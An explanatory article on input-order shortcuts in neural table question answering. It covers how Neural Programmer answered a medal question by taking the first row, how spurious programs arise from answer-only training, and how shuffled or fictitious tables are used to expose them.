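# Shortcut learning in neural question answering: correct answers taken from input order instead of the intended operation

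## What is an input-order shortcut in question answering?

Question answering over tables means answering an ordinary-language question from the contents of a table. A model can sometimes do this correctly by returning whatever is in a certain position, usually the top row, without doing the comparison or count that the question asks for. Such a rule is called an input-order shortcut, or order shortcut.

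| Nation | Gold |
|---|---|
| Norway | 10 |
| Canada | 7 |
| Japan | 4 |
| Chile | 1 |
| Total | 22 |

A table lists four nations and their gold medal counts, and a model is asked "which nation earned the most gold medals?" The model could compare the counts, find that 10 is the largest, and return the name in that row. It could also ignore the counts and return the name in the first row. Both methods give Norway, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found that a table model called Neural Programmer answered this question correctly by selecting the first row.

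Now shuffle the rows, keeping each name beside its own number.

| Nation | Gold |
|---|---|
| Japan | 4 |
| Total | 22 |
| Norway | 10 |
| Chile | 1 |
| Canada | 7 |

Comparing the nations still gives Norway, but taking the first row now gives Japan. Norway comes first in 24 of the 120 possible orders of the five rows, so the first-row rule is right for one order in five. It answers "Total" just as often. Changing the numbers would also separate the methods. If Canada had 12 medals in the original table and the rows stayed in place, comparing the nations would give Canada, while the first-row rule would still return Norway.

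The largest value in the Gold column is 22, but it belongs to the Total row, which is not a nation. A correct computation must therefore exclude that row before comparing values. On the original table, a model that takes the first row does better than a model that compares all the numbers and overlooks the total. Real tables also have this structure. *FREB-TQA* (Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues, 2024), a collection of robustness tests for table models, includes a table that lists Bolivia's departments by their number of deputies, from La Paz with 29 down to Pando with 5, followed by a Total row of 130.

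### Operations, programs and training answers

The intended operation is the computation that the question asks for, in this case finding the nation with the largest value in the Gold column. A superlative question asks for the item with the largest or smallest value. Order shortcuts work best on these questions because a table sorted by that value has the item in its first or last row.

Many table models turn the question into a program, a sequence of operations that a computer then runs on the table to produce the answer. In semantic parsing, the field that translates sentences into executable form, the usual term is "logical form". Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, use a language for such programs in which every row carries an index number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Leaving out the step that prints the nation's name, the two methods look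 like this in their notation:

- `argmax(Type.Row, λx[Gold.Number.x])`, which takes, of all rows, the one with the largest number under Gold;
- `argmin(Type.Row, Index)`, which takes, of all rows, the one with the smallest index, meaning the top one.

The programs differ only in what they rank the rows by and which end of the ranking they keep. As written, the `argmax` program would return the Total row, so a correct version needs a further condition. The `argmin` program is a spurious program, one that gives the right answer on a table without expressing what the question means. *It was the training data pruning too!* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) explains the term with the same medal example.

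Other models don't write a program. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice with large language models, which is to write the table out as one sequence of text, a step called linearisation, and put it in the prompt with the question. Linearisation gives the rows an order that the facts about nations and medals don't have, and Norway comes first after the column headings.

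For any of these models, the training data often leave open how it should reach the answer. Under answer-only supervision, also called weak supervision, the model learns from questions, tables and final answers, without the steps in between. Pasupat and Liang trained their parser this way, and *TAPAS* (2020), a later table model, also learned from only the answers in their data. For the medal table, the training example would consist of the question, the table and the word "Norway". Both programs fit this example, provided the correct one excludes the totals.

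### Shortcut learning

Shortcuts occur well beyond tables. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder test conditions, such as real-world use. Shortcut learning occurs when a model learns such a rule during training.

Their toy demonstration also depends on position. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer indicated the category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by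 shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People expect shape to be the rule that matters, but the network had no way to learn that from the training pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the data on which they succeed, and the medal question illustrates their scheme. A rule that always answers "Total" fails even on the training tables. A model that has memorised the answer to every training question succeeds on those tables but fails on new ones. "Take the first row" also succeeds on new tables if they are sorted in the same way, but fails when the order changes. Only the intended operation succeeds in all these cases. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set, however large, therefore cannot distinguish the intended operation from "take the first row". Distinguishing them requires test tables with a different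 row order.

An older name for the problem is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and expression. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

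### WikiTableQuestions and its sorted tables

Much of the evidence on order shortcuts in tables comes from one dataset, WikiTableQuestions, which Pasupat and Liang released with their 2015 paper. It holds 22,033 questions over 2,108 Wikipedia tables. Pasupat and Liang picked tables at random from those with at least 8 rows and 5 columns, and paid crowd workers to write trivia questions about them. To get harder questions, they gave the workers one of 36 prompts, for example that the question should require calculation or contain the word "first" or a synonym. Other workers then answered the questions, and Pasupat and Liang kept the ones on which at least two workers agreed, about 69% of the total.

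They also classified 200 of the questions by hand. Simple lookup was enough for 13.5%, while 24.5% needed a superlative. If the sample is representative, about a quarter of the dataset's questions are of a kind where the answer's position in a sorted table can reveal it.

Zhou and colleagues write that rows in table question-answering datasets are sorted "in most cases", but they give no figure. The claim is plausible because people make tables for other people to read. A medal table, for example, exists to rank nations, so its editors put the nation with the most gold at the top. A crowd worker who has to write a question about that table will naturally ask about the ranking. The question therefore tends to use the same column that set the row order, even though nobody planned it.

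Sorting also lets a model use one positional rule for several operations. The top row of a medal table holds the largest number, while the top row of a race result holds the smallest. For example, Zhou and colleagues print the result of a women's 200-metre medley at the 2012 Paralympics, with Sophie Pascoe's 2:25.65 at the top. "Take the first row" answers both "who won the most?" and "who was fastest?", so a model with this rule doesn't have to work out whether to find a maximum or a minimum. A model could also use the last row of a table sorted by votes to answer "Who received the least amount of votes?", an example Zhou and colleagues give. Taking the last row would fail in the medal table because that row holds the totals.

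The standard test does little to expose input-order shortcuts. Pasupat and Liang set aside 20% of the tables for testing and kept them out of training, which rules out memorised answers. But the test tables also come from Wikipedia, whose editors followed the same sorting habits in both sets.

### Order shortcut and order sensitivity

Shuffling the rows is the obvious check, and reading its result takes some care. It applies to order-insensitive questions, those whose correct answer stays the same when rows or columns change places. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) writes the condition for rows as

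Answer(Q, π(T)) = Answer(Q, T),

where Q is the question, T the table and π any reordering of its rows below a fixed header. Values such as dates and ranks travel with their rows, so if the medal table had a Rank column, the 1 would stay beside Norway wherever Norway went. *TableFormer* (2022) rests its own reordering tests on the same reasoning: the meaning of the table has not changed, so ideally the predictions should not change either.

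A model is order-sensitive if its answers change when someone reorders the input. Saying that a model uses an order shortcut is a much stronger claim, because it also explains why the answers change and predicts the particular wrong answer. If Norway and Canada swap rows in the medal table, a model that follows the first-row rule must now answer "Canada". If Chile is moved to the top, the model must answer "Chile", even though Chile has only one medal.

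Accuracy alone does not show this difference. Shuffling only the four nations, with the Total row left at the bottom, gives 24 orders. The first-row rule is right in 6 of them, an accuracy of 25%, and in the other 18 it gives the nation in the top row. Another model might also score 25% but have wrong answers scattered across the table and beyond it, such as the second row, "Total", or a nation that is not in the table. Both are order-sensitive, and to the same degree if one counts only right and wrong answers. They differ in whether the wrong answer changes to match whatever is in the favoured position.

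A model can be sensitive to input order without using a shortcut. It may be worse at finding a row far down a table, or it may lose track of which number belongs to which heading once the columns have moved. Zhou and colleagues try to separate these problems from shortcuts by comparing kinds of question. Some questions, such as how many floors a certain tower has, need only one cell, and sorting the table does not reveal their answers. For questions that need more than one cell, they move the relevant rows to random places and count how often an answer flips between right and wrong. If questions with words like "highest" or "lowest" produce more flips than questions that involve no comparison, they treat the excess as a sign of shortcuts. This is a sensible control because moving rows disrupts both groups alike, but the evidence is indirect. Flip counts do not show which wrong answer the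 model gave, so they cannot show that it named the item in the favoured position.

A shuffle can also leave Norway in the first row, and a model that always picks the first row would then still answer Norway. One unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that a model compared the medals.

### Questions that really are about order

Some questions ask about position. The intended operation for "which nation is listed last?" is to read the bottom row of the table, so a model that gave the same answer after every shuffle would be wrong. Researchers who test for order effects therefore try to remove such questions first. Dong and colleagues searched for words such as "first", "last" and "top", had people check the matches, and removed 3.0% of their WikiTableQuestions evaluation set. Zhou and colleagues removed every question containing any of 13 words, including "before", "after" and "next",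 which eliminated around 10%. A word list alone probably removes too many questions, because "last" often means latest in time, which shuffling doesn't change.

Even a program that researchers present as correct can be an order shortcut. One of Pasupat and Liang's example questions, asked of a table of Olympic Games from 1896 to 2012, is "Greece held its last Summer Olympics in which year?" The program they give as correct collects the rows for Greece and takes the one with the highest index. It returns the right answer, 2004, only because the table is in date order. If the 2004 row were moved above the 1896 row, the same program would return 1896. "Last" surely means most recent here, so a program that matches the question would compare the years.

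## How did one model pick the top medal winner without comparing medals?

Neural Programmer is a neural network that answers a question about a table by writing a short program and running it. *Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the first version and tested it on artificial tables, where it answered most kinds of question correctly more than 99% of the time. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to the Wikipedia tables of WikiTableQuestions. At test time the model selects a single operation at each step, so anyone can read the program behind an answer.

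One copy of Neural Programmer answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, and 15 copies combined reached 37.7%. The best earlier system, Pasupat and Liang's semantic parser, had reached 37.1% using hand-written grammar rules, which Neural Programmer did without. Neelakantan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network that read the table and question as one string and wrote out an answer. It scored 8.9% on development questions with short enough inputs. A decade later, *TabTracer* (2026) lists several methods above 80% on WikiTableQuestions, including one that only prompts the language model Qwen3-32B to reason step by step and scores 80.5%.

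### How the model builds a program

A recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word, turns the question into a list of 256 numbers. A second recurrent network keeps a record of the operations and columns chosen so far. A component called the selector takes both and produces two sets of probabilities, one over the operations and one over the table's columns. In the 2015 version, the probabilities over operations are

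α = softmax(U tanh(W[q; h])),

where q stands for the question, h for the history of earlier choices, W for a learned matrix and U for a matrix with one learned vector per operation. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The formula for columns has the same form, with vectors for the column names in place of U. For the 2016 version, Neelakantan and colleagues gave the selector some further inputs, including a marker for each column that has an entry matching a phrase in the question.

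The model makes this pair of choices four times, so every program has four steps. It has 15 operations to choose from:

| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| reset | selects every row |
| first, last | keep the top or bottom row of those selected |
| previous, next | move the selection up or down by one row |
| argmax, argmin | keep the selected row with the largest or smallest value in the chosen column |
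| >, <, ≥, ≤ | select rows whose value passes a comparison with a number in the question |
| select | selects rows whose entry in the chosen column appears in the question |
| most frequent entry | selects rows that hold the column's most common entry |
| count | returns the number of selected rows |
| print | returns the selected rows' entries in the chosen column |

The row selector carries information between steps. It is a list with one number for each row, 1 if the row is selected and 0 if it is not. All rows start at 1. When a question needs fewer than four steps, the model can fill the spare ones with "reset".

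During training, the model runs all the operations and averages their results, using the selector's probabilities as weights. If "previous" has a probability of 0.8 and "reset" has 0.2, the new row selector is 0.8 times the result of "previous" plus 0.2 times the result of "reset". With this soft selection, the final answer changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so the training procedure can calculate which small adjustments would bring the answer closer to the correct one. At test time, the model switches to hard selection and uses one operation and one column at each step.

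Neelakantan and colleagues also tried hard selection during training, with a reward whenever a program gave the right answer, but the model failed to learn. They suggest that it had to search millions of possible programs for each question and almost never found one that earned a reward. Nine of the operations take a column and six don't, so for a table with five columns the model has 9 × 5 + 6 = 51 choices per step and 51⁴, or about 6.8 million, possible four-step programs.

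Neural Programmer's selector works from the question, the column names, the matches between the question and the table, and its own earlier choices. Reordering the rows changes none of these, so a shuffle can change what the program returns but not which program the model picks. For the same reason, the model can't check whether a column is in descending order before it selects "first".

The other feature is the list of operations. The 2015 version could add, count, subtract, compare, combine selections and look up entries, and none of those operations depended on a row's position. For WikiTableQuestions, Neelakantan and colleagues chose operations that closely matched those in Pasupat and Liang's parser, so they added "first", "last", "previous" and "next". These additions made sense because some of the questions ask about position. But they also let the model express a rule like "take the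 first row", which it could not do before.

### The program for the medal question

Mudrakarta and colleagues trained their own copy of the 2016 model, which answered 33.5% of the development questions correctly, close to the 34.1% in the original paper. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?" it chose the program "reset, prev, first, print" ("prev" is their abbreviation of "previous"). The program changes the row selector as follows when it runs on the medal table from the start.

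| Step | Norway | Canada | Japan | Chile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. reset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. prev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. print (Nation) | "Norway" | | | | |

The second step is "previous", which Neelakantan and colleagues included for questions like "what team is listed previous to belgium?", where the model first selects Belgium's row and then moves up one. The operation gives each row the number that the row below it had. The bottom row has nothing below it, so it gets 0. When every row is selected, the operation therefore only removes the last row, here the Total row, from the selection.

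No step in this program reads a medal count. The model chose the Gold column in each of the first three steps, but "reset", "prev" and "first" ignore the column, so the choice could mislead a reader into thinking that the program used gold medals. Replacing "first" with "argmax" would have made the program compare the counts, because the Gold column was already selected.

Suppose the four nations change places but the Total row stays at the bottom, so the rows run Japan, Norway, Chile, Canada, Total. The model picks the same program. "Prev" removes the Total row and "first" keeps Japan, which is the wrong answer. With "argmax" in the third step, the program would find the 10 beside Norway and return the right nation. The next table compares three programs on this arrangement, the original one, and the shuffled table from the start, which had Japan at the top, Total second and Canada at the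 bottom.

| Program | Original order | Nations shuffled, Total at the bottom | All rows shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset, prev, first, print | Norway | Japan | Japan |
| reset, reset, argmax, print | Total | Total | Total |
| reset, prev, argmax, print | Norway | Norway | Total |

"Argmax" without "prev" always returns "Total", because 22 is the largest number in the column. Adding "prev" gives the right nation, but only when the Total row is at the bottom. In the last arrangement, "prev" removes Canada instead of the Total row, so "argmax" picks "Total". The program that compares medals therefore also depends on row order, though for a different reason than the program that takes the first row.

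When a shuffle test moves all five rows, the program with "prev" and "argmax" is right only if the Total row ends up at the bottom. That happens in one order out of five, so its accuracy is 20%, the same as that of the program with "first". Unlike that program, it always answers "Total" when it is wrong. If only the nations move, the program with "prev" and "argmax" is right in every order.

Mudrakarta and colleagues say the program they found gets the answer right because the answer isn't in the last row and the rows are in order of gold medals. The second reason is enough. In any table with two or more rows, removing the bottom row can't change which row is at the top, so "prev" doesn't change the result of "first". It would matter before "argmax", as the table above shows, and before "last", which would otherwise return "Total" when the question is who won the fewest.

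The model seems to use "prev" by default on medal tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues gave it tables with an empty question, and on 68 of them it chose "reset, prev, max, print" ("max" is their name for "argmax"). Column names such as "rank", "gold", "silver", "bronze" and "nation" typically drove this choice. The researchers suggest that the model learned to drop the last row because some medal tables in the training data end with totals. But the choice depends on the column names and not on the entries, so the model also drops the last row of medal tables that have no Total row. If the running table ended with Chile, "prev" would remove Chile, and a program that selects the nation with the fewest gold medals would return Japan.

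None of the model's 15 operations removes a row because its label is "Total", and none picks the second-largest value. Every program that returns Norway for this question on the running table therefore has to use a row's position somewhere, so part of the model's dependence on order comes from the operations its designers gave it. But those operations don't explain why the model chose "first" over "argmax", because it could have used "reset, prev, argmax, print", which compares the nations.

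When given this table with an empty question, the model produced a default program that used "argmax" to find the largest value in the Total column, then printed the nation. With the real question, the model replaced "argmax" with "first". Attribution scores from Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the word "gold" triggered the change.

The model did not always use "first" when asked about medals. It sometimes compared numbers, but a small change in wording could change which column it used. In slides for a talk on their paper, Mudrakarta and colleagues show its program for "Which country won the most medals?", which finds the row with the largest value under "total" and returns the nation, Cuba. When they changed the question to "Which country won the most number of medals?", the model used the largest value under "bronze" instead and answered Argentina. The two questions mean the same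 thing, so at most one of the answers can be right.

Other copies of Neural Programmer might have handled the medal question differently. Neelakantan and colleagues trained 15 copies that differed only in their random starting values. For 50.5% of the development questions, at least one of the 15 copies gave the right answer, but a single copy answered only about 34% correctly, so the copies must have succeeded on partly different questions. The medal program is evidence about the one copy that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined.

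### Why "first" and "argmax" agree on a sorted column

Neelakantan and colleagues define both operations by formulas that also work with the fractional weights of soft selection. Write r[i] for row i's number in the row selector before the step, and v[i] for its value in the chosen column. The new numbers are

first[i] = max(0, r[i] − Σ r[k]), summing over all rows k above row i;

argmax[i] = max(0, r[i] − Σ r[k]), summing over all rows k with v[k] > v[i].

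Each operation starts with a row's own weight and subtracts the weights of certain other rows. "First" subtracts the weights of all rows above it, while "argmax" subtracts the weights of all rows with larger values. With the four nations selected, Canada's result is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 under both operations, under "first" because Norway is above it and under "argmax" because Norway has more gold medals.

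The match is exact in general. The following derivation isn't in either paper but follows directly from the formulas. Suppose the values fall strictly from the top of the table down to the last row before the totals, and the Total row has a weight of 0. For any nation, the rows above it are then exactly the nations with larger values. The Total row also has a larger value, but it contributes nothing to the sum because its weight is 0. Both formulas therefore subtract the same amount from every nation. The Total row itself starts at 0 and can't go below that, so it gets 0 from both. Hence

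first[i] = argmax[i] for every row i,

whatever the weights of the nations are, including fractions.

On such a table, moving probability from "argmax" on the Gold column to "first" doesn't change the row selector, the answer or the training error, so the example can't push the model towards either operation. The column has to be fully sorted because an earlier step could have selected any set of rows. If all the nations are still selected with a weight of 1, as in the medal program, the top row only needs to hold the largest value, with no other nation sharing it.

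The equality depends on the Total row having a weight of exactly 0, which soft selection may not achieve. In the earlier case, the second step gives "prev" a probability of 0.8 and "reset" 0.2, so the nations all have a weight of 1 and the Total row has 0.2. "First" then gives Norway a weight of 1 and every other row 0, while "argmax" gives Norway 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and the Total row 0.2. If the last step prints the Nation column, "first" produces exactly the right answer and "argmax" a slightly wrong one, so the training error is lower for "first".

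Unlike "first", "argmax" also depends on the model selecting the right column. If the selector is still divided between Gold and Bronze, and Canada leads in bronze, "argmax" will split its answer between Norway and Canada, while "first" will return only Norway. These worked examples don't measure what happened during training, but they show that a sorted medal table with a Total row can favour the shortcut before the model has learned to make its other choices reliably.

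"First" and "argmax" can give different results when there is a tie for the top value. If Norway and Canada both had 10 gold medals, "argmax" would keep both, while "first" would keep only Norway. Such ties occur in real questions. Pasupat and Liang print a table of Olympic Games in which 2008 and 2012 share the record of 204 participating nations, so the correct answer to "Which years have the most participating countries?" is both years. "Argmax" on that column returns both, while "last" returns only 2012. A tie lower down doesn't matter as long as the leader is in the selection. If Canada and Japan both had 7 medals, "first" and "argmax" would still give Norway, and they would differ only if an earlier step had removed Norway.

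Similarly, in a column that rises strictly from top to bottom, such as the times in a race result, "first" picks the same row as "argmin", and "last" picks the same row as "argmax". In a falling column, "last" picks the same row as "argmin", again provided the totals are excluded.

### How many correct answers came from such programs?

Neelakantan and colleagues grouped their model's correct answers on the development questions by the operations in the programs that produced them. Programs that used "first" or "last" and then "print" produced 9.5% of the correct answers, and programs that used "argmax" or "argmin" and then "print" produced 13.5%. The model answered 34.1% of the 2,831 development questions correctly, so these shares come to about 92 and 130 questions.

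Not all 92 of them are shortcuts. The paper's example from this group is "what opponent is listed last on the table?", where the model is supposed to read the bottom row. Questions that use "first" or "last" to refer to time are harder to classify, since the top or bottom row holds the answer only when the table is in date order.

The share of shortcuts could also be higher than 9.5%. Another 27.1% of the correct answers came from programs that used "select" together with a positional operation, "argmax" or "argmin", a group the paper doesn't break down further. Some of these programs do compare values. For "who had more silver medals, cuba or brazil?" the model selected the rows for the two countries and then took the one with the larger number under "silver". "First" would have been less reliable for this question, because a table sorted by gold medals isn't necessarily sorted by silver.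 Selecting the two countries also leaves out any Total row, so the model didn't need "prev".

Finding what share of answers came from shortcuts would require comparing each question with its program or running the programs on altered tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues used altered tables, and the accuracy of their copy of the model fell from 33.5% to 23%.

Neelakantan and colleagues noticed in 2016 that a right answer could come from a program that doesn't always work. When asked "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?", their model selected Brown's row, moved down one row, applied "last" and printed the name. When asked which team was listed before Belgium, it selected Belgium's row, moved up one, applied "first" and printed the team. They note that both programs are correct only if "select" matches a single entry in the table. If Brown had served twice, for instance, the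 program would have found the successor to his second term.

The paper doesn't mention row order when discussing the program for Brown's successor, but that program depends on the rows being in date order, as does the one for Greece's last Olympics. If the table listed the newest director first, the same four steps would return Brown's predecessor.

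## Why does training on correct answers teach the wrong operation?

When a model is trained only on answers, a program that performs the intended operation gets the same credit as one that reaches the correct answer on one table by luck. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, worked out how many of these lucky programs there are and created altered tables to expose them. Their main example is a table of athletics results.

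| Venue | Year | Event | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 2001 | 400m | 47.12 | 2nd |
| Finland | 2003 | 400m | 46.69 | 1st |
| Germany | 2005 | 400m | 46.62 | 11th |
| Thailand | 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st |
| China | 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th |

The answer to the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" is Thailand. The paper contains at least five different ways to pick the Thailand row.

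| How the program picks the row | Status |
|---|---|
| Of the 1st-place rows, the one furthest down the table | correct |
| Of the 1st-place rows, the one with the latest year | correct |
| Of the 1st-place rows, the one with the longest time | spurious |
| The row whose year is one less than the year in the bottom row | spurious |
| Of the relay rows, the top one | spurious |

The relay program is an order shortcut. The first program also uses a row's position and, like the program for Greece's last Olympics, works only because the table is in date order. Pasupat and Liang still count it as correct.

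Some spurious programs are easy to detect from the question's wording. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge-Aware Conversational Semantic Parsing Over Web Tables*, give the question "Which city hosted the Summer Olympics in 2008?", which a program can answer by looking for the row where the country is China. They keep only programs whose condition shares a word with the question, which removes that program but keeps the one that looks for 2008. This filter would not remove the longest-time program above, because that program does use "1st".

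Numeric answers add another ambiguity. In the medal table with Norway at the top, the answer to "how many nations are listed?" is 4, which is also Japan's gold count, so a program that prints Japan's gold count is scored as correct. To handle such cases, Neelakantan and colleagues trained Neural Programmer mainly on the smaller of two errors, one for calculating the number and one for looking it up. When an answer phrase appeared in several cells, they used only the cell that the model already rated most probable. Both choices are reasonable when nobody has marked the right cell, but they can also reinforce an early wrong guess.

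### Finding every program that fits

Longer programs are too numerous for any computer to list them all. Earlier parsers therefore used beam search, which builds programs piece by piece and keeps only the best-scoring pieces at each size, so it can discard a piece that the correct program needs.

Pasupat and Liang instead group pieces by their results. "The 1st-place row furthest down" and "the top relay row" both select the Thailand row. The result of every combination depends only on the results of its parts, so any next step, such as "return the venue", gives the same result for both, and the search only has to keep one of them.

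The search first groups partial programs by type, size and result, keeps one from each group, and records which groups can lead to the right answer. A second pass then writes out all the programs in those groups. The first pass created about 153,000 groups per question on average, and the second needed about 2,000. The method finds every program up to the size limit that gives the right answer.

To check whether their search found the correct program, Pasupat and Liang tried to write programs by hand for the first 300 training questions of WikiTableQuestions and succeeded for 84%. The search found the handwritten program for 76% of the 300. Their 2015 parser had found it for 53.5% of the first 200 questions, so the samples differ somewhat. The new system also had more general rules for building programs, but beam search guided by the older system's scores reached only 53.7%, which suggests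 that the search method accounts for most of the gain.

The search found about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer. On the 252 questions with a handwritten program, about 3,000 on average were equivalent to the correct program. If those questions are typical, nearly nine in ten of these programs are spurious.

A trained model doesn't necessarily have a nine in ten chance of learning a spurious program, because it learns one way of choosing programs for all its training questions, and most programs that get one answer right by luck fail on other questions. "Take the top relay row", for example, is useless for a table without relays. But "take the first row" also gives the right answer on every other table that an editor has sorted by the column in the question. Training on thousands of tables should remove many accidental matches, but it can't remove one that comes from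 a sort order the tables share.

### How fictitious tables expose a program

A fictitious table is an altered copy of the original. Later tests of table models reuse these copies, so the exact changes matter. Pasupat and Liang make them as follows:

- They redraw the entries of each column separately. If all the entries in a column differ, they draw without replacement, so no entry can appear twice. Otherwise they draw with replacement.
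- If a column was sorted, they keep it sorted.
- They keep the same columns, and any entry that matches a phrase in the question, such as "1st", must still appear somewhere.

One of their copies of the athletics table, printed with four rows, looks like this:

| Venue | Year | Event | Time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2001 | relay | 46.62 | 7th |
| Germany | 2003 | 400m | 180.32 | 1st |
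| China | 2005 | relay | 47.12 | 1st |
| Hungary | 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 7th |

The last 1st place is now in China. The longest-time program returns Germany and the relay program returns Finland, so this copy exposes both.

Unlike a row shuffle, these changes also alter the facts. Germany now has a time that belonged to China, so someone has to work out the new answer.

The two correct programs still agree on this copy because the years are still in order. The rule that keeps them in order also means that the copies can fail to distinguish an order shortcut from the intended operation. The paper doesn't discuss this, but it follows from the construction. For example, without its Total row, the medal table has gold counts of 10, 7, 4 and 1, and the Gold column runs from largest to smallest in every fictitious copy. The top row always has the most gold medals, whichever nation is listed there,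 so "first" and "argmax" return the same nation no matter how many copies are made.

With the Total row included, the column reads 10, 7, 4, 1, 22, which isn't sorted. The numbers can then appear in any order, so the two programs can disagree, although the word "Total" may also end up beside any number. The programs can also disagree when values repeat, since drawing with replacement can produce a tie for the top value.

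### Labelling the copies

Pasupat and Liang generate 30 copies per question, run every program on all of them, and group the programs that give the same answers on every copy. This produces an average of 1,237 groups per question. People then answer the question on five of the copies, and Pasupat and Liang discard any program whose answers differ from theirs.

They choose the five copies that should leave the least doubt about which group is correct. If every group is equally likely at the start, the remaining uncertainty is

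H = (1/|Q|) Σ |F| log |F|,

where |Q| is the number of groups and each F is a set of groups that give the same answers on the chosen copies. Suppose there are three groups. On one copy they answer China, Germany and China, and on another Finland, China and China. Either copy alone leaves two groups together, so H = (1/3)(2 log₂ 2), about 0.67 bits. Using both copies separates all three groups and H falls to 0. Pasupat and Liang check every possible choice of five copies out of 30, which is 142,506 choices per question.

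For about 141 questions, the crowd workers' answers removed 92.1% of the spurious programs. That count starts with the 177 questions on which at least two workers agreed about the original table, and leaves out the 11.3% for which the workers' answers eliminated every program and another 9% for which they eliminated the correct group but left others. Some of these failures came from the copies, which could, for example, put a person's death before their birth. When the researchers used the handwritten programs to supply perfect answers for 252 questions, the filter removed 98.3% of the spurious programs.

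Pasupat and Liang also tried keeping programs that disagreed with the workers on just one copy. That cut the share of questions with no surviving program to 3%, but the filter then removed only 78% of spurious programs.

Removing 92.1% of roughly 22,000 spurious programs per question would still leave about 1,700. The filter also cannot distinguish programs that agree on every copy. If the column stays sorted in every copy, "first" and "argmax" always give the same answer, so the filter groups them together and treats both as correct. A high removal rate is therefore weak evidence that the filter removes order shortcuts.

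### Why "first" can be easier to learn than "argmax"

Even when both operations give the right answer, "argmax" depends on the choice of column and "first" doesn't. The formula that updates Neural Programmer's row selector shows how this can affect training. Leaving out the other operations, row i receives

P(first) · first[i] + P(argmax) · Σ P(column j) · argmax[i, j],

where P is a probability from the selector and the sum runs over the columns. The rest of this argument is an inference from the formula, not a published finding.

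In a version of the medal table without the Total row and with added columns for silver and bronze, Norway leads in gold and silver, and Canada leads in bronze. Early in training, the selector might give "first" and "argmax" a probability of 0.5 each, and give the Gold, Silver and Bronze columns probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

If the last step prints the Nation column, "first" contributes 0.5 to the probability of Norway and "argmax" contributes 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.3, for a total of 0.8. "Argmax" also gives Canada the remaining 0.2. Moving 0.1 of probability from "argmax" to "first" raises Norway's total to 0.84, while moving 0.1 the other way lowers it to 0.76. Training reduces the error by making the correct answer, Norway, more probable, so this example trains the model to favour "first".

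When the model uses "argmax", its probability of answering Norway is s, the total probability of all columns in which Norway has the largest value. Silver counts towards s even though it is the wrong column. Here s is 0.6, so each unit of probability moved from "argmax" to "first" adds 1 − s, or 0.4, to Norway's probability. If Norway led in all three columns, s would be 1 and training on this example would favour neither operation. Because s cannot exceed 1, the example can never push the model towards "argmax".

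Training also teaches the model to prefer Gold and Silver over Bronze, which should close the gap. But these adjustments pass through "argmax", so they shrink as the model uses "argmax" less. If the probability of "argmax" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the adjustments to the column choice shrink to about a sixth of their previous size. A model that starts to rely on "first" therefore learns more slowly which column to compare.

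Unsorted tables push back. Let f be the share of training tables on which the top row holds the answer, and suppose that s is the same for all of them. Minimising the average of −log(probability of the correct answer) gives

P(first) = (f − s)/(1 − s),

or zero if s is larger than f. With f = 0.9 and s = 0.6, "first" settles at 0.75, and the model will select it at test time. If the model learns the columns well enough for s to reach 0.9, the shortcut disappears. By this reasoning, the shortcut survives only while the top row is more reliable than the model's choice of column.

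The relevant f may be much higher for medal questions than for the whole dataset, because the selector can learn to choose differently for tables with columns such as "gold" and "nation". The calculation leaves out the other 13 operations, a smaller penalty for wrong cells, and details of the training method. It shows why training could favor "first", but it can't establish that this happened in the model that Mudrakarta and colleagues examined.

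### How readily models learn shortcuts

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, directly tested how the share of shortcut questions affects learning. Their models answered questions about text passages, and the shortcuts relied on matching words rather than on position.

Each question has an easy and a hard version. For "When did Luther graduate?", the hard passage contains two years, 1501 and 1506, and the model has to connect "graduate" with "received his master's degree". The easy passage contains only 1506, so a model can answer by looking for any year.

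The researchers then varied the proportion of easy questions in training from 0% to 90%. On hard test questions, a model called BiDAF had an F1 score of 69% when it had trained only on hard questions and 55% when 90% of its training questions were easy. (F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.) So the shortcut questions made the model worse at the intended skill, but it still had much of that skill.

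Shortcuts were also easier to learn. The language model BERT needed 250 training steps to score 90% on its training data when all the questions were easy, and 350 when all were hard. When it could use only part of its last layer, 96 units were enough to reach 91% on the easy questions, compared with 384 on the hard ones.

When 90% of the training questions were easy, BiDAF's score on easy test questions rose quickly during the first 300 steps, while its score on hard ones stayed fairly level for the 800 steps after that. Lai and colleagues suggest that once the shortcut answers most training questions, too few remain for the model to learn anything else. Similarly, in the column argument, if f is close to 1, "first" causes errors on few tables. Their results make that argument more plausible, but they don't test "first" against "argmax".

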